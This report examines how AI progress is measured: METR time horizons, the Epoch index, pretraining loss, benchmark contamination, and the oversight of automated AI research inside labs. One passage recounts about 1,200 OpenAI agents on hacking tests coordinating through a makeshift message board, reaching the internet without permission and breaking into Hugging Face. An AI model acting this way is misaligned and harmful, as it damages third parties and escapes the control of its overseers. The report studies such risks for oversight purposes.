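| Models included | Horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

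The revision put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. The best model a year later would have a horizon of about 19 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 93 hours at the fastest.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's older task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

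Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about those times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons moved much more. For example, METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and taking them into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler needs more data from METR to test this.

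Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress each time, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to curve instead of assuming a straight line. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range around 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore reflect how difficulty varies across the tasks rather than faster improvement in the models.

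### Where METR's tasks ran out

At any of these rates, a fixed set of tasks soon becomes too easy. The January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 then received an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That interval includes both a modest improvement on Opus 4.5 and a twelvefold one.

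In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. A simplified calculation shows that five is too few, because completing one more task can more than double the estimate. Suppose *k* is 1 and the estimate depends only on five 16-hour tasks. Completing two of them gives a horizon of about 11 hours, completing three gives 24 hours, and completing four gives 64 hours.

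METR publishes the best public graph of AI progress, but it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, which makes the graph imprecise for the most capable models. It could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. Its time-horizon page also leaves out some models because each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks and staff are limited.

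On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's position, then, is that its old way of measuring can't keep up with AI's rapid improvement.

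Even a precise figure for very long tasks would be hard to interpret. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job with no help. METR's tasks can't show which, because each is self-contained, while most work that lasts months involves other people.

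The gap between these tasks and ordinary work is already large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from models' Epoch index scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours manages about one hour of OpenAI's own work. The graphs seem to measure something other than ordinary work, rather than being wrong, as Naam concludes. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that its human times are closer to those of a newcomer than of an experienced employee. But anyone who uses the graphs to predict when AI will replace workers will expect it far too early.

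### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't depend on one set of tasks or on timing people. It treats each benchmark as having a difficulty and each AI system as having an ability, and estimates them all together from a large table of scores. The expected score of a system with ability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

1 ÷ [1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>]

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Here are three imaginary systems and two imaginary benchmarks, both with an *a* of 0.1:

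| System's ability | Score on an easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Score on a hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The step from 150 to 170 adds only four points on the easy benchmark, which is almost saturated, but 38 on the hard one. On the index, it is a 20-point gain in ability whichever benchmark is used. Because the middle system was tested on both benchmarks, Epoch can place a weak system tested only on the easy one on the same scale as a strong system tested only on the hard one. New benchmarks can therefore replace old ones without interrupting the series, which is difficult with METR's suite.

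Epoch AI fixes its capability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. At the earlier rate, the record would have reached about 168 by 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and beat GPT-6 Astra's 169. Fable was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, but a single release can't establish a new trend. Smaller increases in the record may be noise. For example, the uncertainty intervals for Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1 a month later overlap.

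The index did speed up once, when companies began to train "reasoning" models. They train these models through reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a speed-up around that time in three of four measures, including its own index and METR's horizon. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why progress on it didn't accelerate.

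The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models accelerated similarly in late 2025, to about twice their earlier rate. Some people attribute this to AI agents helping with Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could simply be the change in training that sped up OpenAI's models, arriving a year later. If so, each company has had one jump, and there is less reason to expect a third jump overall. The data for each company are sparse, so neither explanation is secure.

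Like an IQ score, the index doesn't show what a person or system with that score can do on a given day, and its points are equal only because the formula defines them that way. It also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic's own index shows a different recent trend from Epoch's. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation for the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding skills matter more for AI that improves AI. However, relying on that index means trusting a company to choose the tests for its own models.

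### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. If it always gives the right piece a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. In these two examples, it is 2 and 1.67.

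Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the most important thing to track is loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. He sees most other training methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a computer needs fewer bits to store text it could mostly have guessed. Unlike a benchmark, loss requires no exam questions or data on how long people take to complete tasks, and it still shows small improvements long after most exams have become too easy.

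OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%, whereas standard scaling laws predict a slowdown.

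A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI fixed its problems, used its backlog of ideas, and then took advantage of computing power it already had. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model at the bend in the graph as two years of research coming together. The slow period also makes the new rate of improvement look faster by comparison. If OpenAI's loss had been falling by a healthier 0.05 a year before 2026, the new rate would be about three times the old one instead of seven. If the gains came from a backlog, they should slow in 2027 as it runs out, whereas a real acceleration in research should continue.

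Some of the bend may also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. It also changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so averages from before and after the change can't be compared directly unless OpenAI corrected for this. That change happened long before 2026, so it could affect the slow part of the graph but doesn't explain the bend.

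Comparisons between companies are harder still. Their models learn from different text, and a model predicts text better when that text resembles its training data. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) had to use ordinary benchmarks to compare training methods from different years, even though the benchmarks added noise. Loss is most useful for comparing a company's new models with its earlier ones.

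The most serious objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Epoch index usually rises 14 points a year, so that gap represents about a year and a half of progress. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. A government that had relied on OpenAI's loss curve would have concluded that the company was making no progress, even though its models were learning to reason.

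Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He regards loss as an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. He mainly objects to using loss to limit how far companies may go, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. These objections show how loss could become a less useful measure. OpenAI has little reason to keep its loss artificially high now, but a limit would give it one.

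### How good scores become misleading

METR's January 2026 suite was nearly saturated after about a month. Faulty questions make the problem worse. If 2% of a benchmark's questions are broken, a perfect system scores 98%, and nobody can tell from the score whether the failures come from the system or the test. Kwa notes that at this error rate, METR would estimate every model's 99% time horizon to be zero.

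**Training on test questions** is harder to detect. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of programming, uses real problems from public software projects, so the answers are on the internet. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. A month later, a study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' fixes that passed the tests. Rejecting correct solutions lowers the score, while training on the problems and accepting inadequate fixes raise it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

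A company can improve its score without having the actual questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection whose task topics are public. Training a model on cybersecurity contests might therefore lengthen its measured horizon without making it much better at other software work. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from general progress.

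**Test set-up** includes the tools a model can use, its instructions and how much it may write. ARC-AGI-3's two very different scores for Astra are an extreme case. When METR changed the software that runs its tests in January 2026, it repeated the old tasks with five models:

| Model | Horizon with the old software | Horizon with the new software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
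| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

METR found statistically significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which did better with the old software. Most of the other changes could be due to chance. Even so, o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 68% to 32%. The statistical method also affects the results. Alexander Barry found in a March 2026 note for METR that capping tasks at eight hours would reduce the 50% horizons by 10–15%.

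A company's influence over a benchmark can make its results less believable even if nobody cheats. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI had funded and largely seen. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders couldn't verify that it complied. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model. But OpenAI's access to the answers still makes its 25% result less believable. Benchmark designers can easily avoid this problem by disclosing their funders at the start and keeping a set of questions that the funders never see.

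### Chips and money

The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues ranks trends in computing power among its most robust signals. One reason to trust these trends is that developers can't raise a count of computer chips by training a model on the test, as they can with a benchmark score.

However, a chip count doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and companies keep learning to do more with the same chips. Patel and Han estimated that between 2019 and 2025, better data raised the efficiency of pretraining 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, one chip using 2025 methods could do the work of 44 using 2019 methods. Their experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in California's law, so the figure could be quite different for the largest models. But with any improvement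 of this kind, developers can train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

Spending is a weaker signal than the number of chips because prices change. If a company spends twice as much on computing while the price rises by 25%, it gets only 60% more. Spending could also fall sharply after a bad month on the stock market, even if the models haven't changed. Investment is still useful for estimating what companies will be able to build in a year or two, if monitors check it against actual data centres.

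If a government tracked only the most robust signals, it would have good data on the supply of computing but much less on the automation of AI research, which, according to the RAND study, is more relevant to sudden gains. It makes more sense to use chip data to decide which companies need close attention and then examine what their models can do.

### What the measures catch together

The measures have different blind spots, so some changes that one would miss should appear in another. The table gives the likely effect of four developments:

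| Development | Time horizon and Epoch index | Pretraining loss | Chip counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning gets much more out of an existing model | Rise on tasks similar to those in training | No change | Little change |
| A company trains a much better base model and keeps it secret | No change until testers get access | Falls, but outsiders see it only if the company publishes it | May reveal a new data centre |
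| A new method needs a tenth of the computing power | Rise if the company uses the savings to train a better model | Falls in the same case | No change |
| Models become much better at choosing research questions | Little change | Uncertain | No change |

The gap between the graphs in late 2026 fits none of these rows exactly. OpenAI's loss broke its trend, while the Epoch index and METR's own capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, offered on 5 December in a lightly reviewed note, that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, whereas most capability tests let it write at length before answering. A simpler possibility is that the loss figures cover only OpenAI, while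 the Epoch index follows whichever company is ahead. If OpenAI was catching up in pretraining, its loss curve could bend without much effect on the index.

Agreement between measures can also be misleading. The Epoch index and the time horizon both accelerated around 2024, but both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, and although it is strong evidence that AI got better at work with checkable answers, it is much weaker evidence about everything else.

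METR has started to test some of the rest. For its November update, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. If a later model designs an evaluation that METR's staff want to use, that would be better evidence of progress towards automated research than another few points on the Epoch index. But a few experts would have to read and judge every design, and companies could dispute their judgement much more easily than a computer's marking.

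## Whether outsiders can see AI research being automated

A public benchmark can show that a model is good at AI research tasks, but not how much faster a company's research has become. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concludes that measuring this speed-up requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That evidence matters because AI that speeds up its own development could bring AGI much sooner than past trends suggest, and the speed-up would begin with models the public can't use.

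### How the feedback loop would work

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could speed up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Its co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

AI systems that can do research add to a company's workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and the loop repeats. The company can use software improvements in its research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

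Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI to do the work of 20 million researchers. The company can generate roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and one benchmark suggests that a model needs about 500,000 to do a researcher's day of work. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

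However, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The pace of progress therefore depends on *r*, which is roughly how many times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which *r* is about 1.4. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In the last of these, each doubling takes about 31% longer than the one before.

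| | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 39 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 41 months | 12.5 years |

Existing data can't rule out any of these columns. The central estimates for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the 90% interval extends below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

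Other obstacles could slow the loop even if *r* is high. Training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may stay hard to automate. The most serious may be limited computing power for experiments. If researchers have to test ideas at larger and larger scales as models grow, the limited evidence suggests software alone couldn't sustain an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has enough data to tell whether researchers have to do this. Chan and colleagues think the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting close.

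### More tasks and more progress

A company can automate many research tasks without producing better models much faster. As in software projects, the tasks that AI can't speed up will soon limit the whole process.

Kwa applies this to code. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding and can't go any faster, even instant coding could only double their output of useful code. If a company's code output rises much more than that, some of the extra code is probably going into ideas that weren't worth testing before.

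Experts also disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, staff would have to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. So a regulator who learned only that staff were four times as productive could conclude that progress had hardly changed or that it had nearly doubled.

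### What the companies disclose

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI didn't specify how often the system must succeed to count as an intern. The claim may be true, but it allows for a lot of human help. Between January and July, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

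A second OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

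OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and one other type of task, at which agents succeed less often. If monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though agents haven't improved at either type. The success rate can also understate progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

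Anthropic has published figures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that companies track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Google has said that it uses AI "to different degrees" in almost all its coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, which gives outsiders no figure to track.

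| Disclosure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Delegated tasks that agents finished alone | Tasks researchers kept, and how much each task mattered |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, in August | Time that agents spent running | Whether the work was useful |
| Anthropic: over 80% of approved code, in May | Code written by AI | Choosing what to build and judging the results |
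| Anthropic: 26% of research and development work, in August | Work AI completed with only high-level supervision | Whether research as a whole got faster |

Each figure is useful for following one company over time. Anthropic's rose from 1% in March to 26%, a large change even if the definition is imperfect. But OpenAI's 46% doesn't mean it is ahead of Anthropic, because OpenAI's figure is a success rate and Anthropic's is a share of all the work.

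### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

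METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The main measurement is Anthropic's own capability index, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

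METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Globaia, which summarised the assessment, says the gain comes mainly from AI that assists researchers, and that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's research therefore seems to have accelerated well before full automation, and a monitor who waited for full automation would have missed the speed-up.

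Someone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration too. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of models that Anthropic hasn't released.

AI models can also do harm before they are released. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking hacking tests separately coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On 7 August, it restricted internal use of the model Astra because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI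 announced that conclusion more than three weeks later.

The public saw less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on hidden evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

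Outsiders have some reason to want more than a company's word. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to a doubling.

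That doubling matters to Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about these risks, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence. Outside review can catch weak arguments, but at present it happens only when the company invites it.

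### What companies have to report

Three sets of rules require some reporting, but none requires a standard measure of how much AI research is automated.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose how much of their AI research is automated. As enacted in 2025, it requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could comply without giving a figure for AI's share of its research. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which might alert officials to an escaped model but not to a steady rise in automation. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice agree to give regulators a safety report on a model by the time they put it on the European market, which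 may be long after the model started doing research internally.

Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting either covers internal research use inadequately or doesn't specify any indicators. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report information for three purposes:

| Purpose | What companies could report |
|---|---|
| Estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is | How they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much computing power, data and slow training runs hold them back |
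| Notice one beginning | The share of research contributions that AI produces, and how fast algorithms become more efficient |
| Judge whether people remain in control | How they decide to expand internal use, which important decisions involve AI, how they oversee it, and any incidents |

Anthropic's three measures cover part of each row. The first row is the least familiar to the public but may be the most valuable, because its spending figures would help researchers estimate *r*. With a better estimate, a government could judge whether automation was likely to accelerate progress for years or run into diminishing returns.

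Chan and colleagues would apply the strongest rules to companies whose systems are best at AI research. Governments could also require independent evaluators to test a system before the company uses it internally, or place inspectors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

Anthropic's reason for its redactions is also the main objection to compulsory reporting, since a competitor could learn a lot from which experiments a company funds. A government office that held every leading company's research data would also be an obvious target for spies. Companies could instead report totals to the public and give the details only to auditors. The share of computing power that goes to experiments, for example, reveals much less than the experiments themselves. Some useful evidence would still have to be kept from the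 public, but officials could see it without the company choosing what to show them.

Sarma and colleagues note that companies may also fear that reporting honestly will bring regulation or bad publicity. If only one company reports, it alone takes this risk, which is an argument for requiring all of them to report. Sarma and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements that the government helps to arrange. They think relying on outsiders to guess from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

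The largest companies can probably afford regular audits. METR's investigation took about 27 person-weeks of its own staff time, roughly half a year's work for one person, plus some time from Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Small companies would find regular audits harder to afford, so it makes sense to limit them to frontier companies.

Companies could also manipulate the figures. Suppose a company records 100 research tasks, of which AI does 60. If it splits each of the 40 human tasks in two, AI's share falls from 60% to 43% with no change in who does the work. Auditors can catch crude tricks like this if the rules define a task and the auditors can inspect the records. They can also compare AI's reported share with the company's spending on AI agents. A company that changed its working habits to get a better number would be harder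 to detect.

Even honestly reported figures can be ambiguous. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, although they had far more of it than any report would contain. Compulsory reporting therefore won't clearly show that an intelligence explosion has begun, but it would let people compare companies and notice changes, which they can hardly do now.

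OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called at the same time for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that reporting would be too burdensome for the leading companies, but those companies would also have a say in which figures become standard.

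### Proposals for Congress

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes that the House and Senate set up a joint committee to deal with the dangers of automated AI research. Members of both chambers could then work from the same evidence, and Congress could give the committee the power to demand documents. The committee would still have to persuade both chambers to pass any law it drafted.

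Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks, which would also include people from outside government. Such a commission could include more technical experts than a committee of legislators. Baird would require independent reviewers inside the companies without waiting for the commission's findings.

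Congress could see more of the existing evidence before it creates either body. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the parts of METR's assessment that the public can't read.

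## How past AI forecasts have fared

Within weeks, METR's findings at Anthropic led several well-known forecasters to move up their dates for very advanced AI. How much to trust the new dates depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

### The early record

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2015), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast.

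Most early predictions were informal and had vague targets, and 95 is a small dataset, so this result is mainly of historical interest, but it offers a simple check on newer forecasts. If people are only repeating a habit of placing AGI a fixed number of years away, their predicted date should move about one year later every year. Recent forecasts have instead moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The wait therefore shrank from about 50 years to seven, although Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most definitions. Forecasts from models based on computing power also moved earlier. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which drew on estimates of the human brain's computing power, had a median of about 2050, while analyses with newer data give a date around 2030.

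### What AI researchers expected

The best-known forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, up from 738 in the 2022 round. Some estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable.

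| Question | 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2022 survey) | 50% chance by (2023 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines could take over every occupation | 2037 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest the gap arises because full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology, but the question was only about what machines could do. It is more likely that researchers thought of different examples, perhaps writing an email for "every task" and replacing a surgeon for "every occupation". If so, many of them had no settled date for AGI and worked one out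 from the wording of the question.

Sarma and colleagues note that framing a question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year move between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reports in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that almost all of the questions stayed the same, so any effect of framing should be similar in both years. Since both medians moved earlier, researchers probably did come to expect faster progress, even though neither 2047 nor 2116 is a very reliable date.

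The surveys are also hard to prove wrong because they give probabilities. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by the end of 2027, and neither outcome would prove that estimate wrong.

In a later round, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate.

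Experts who follow AI forecasting more closely did somewhat better, but they disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. In 2025, a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, so the more doubtful experts may still have expected AI to be important.

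### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some made for the institute's panel, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

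| Milestone | Whose forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year | Superforecasters | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
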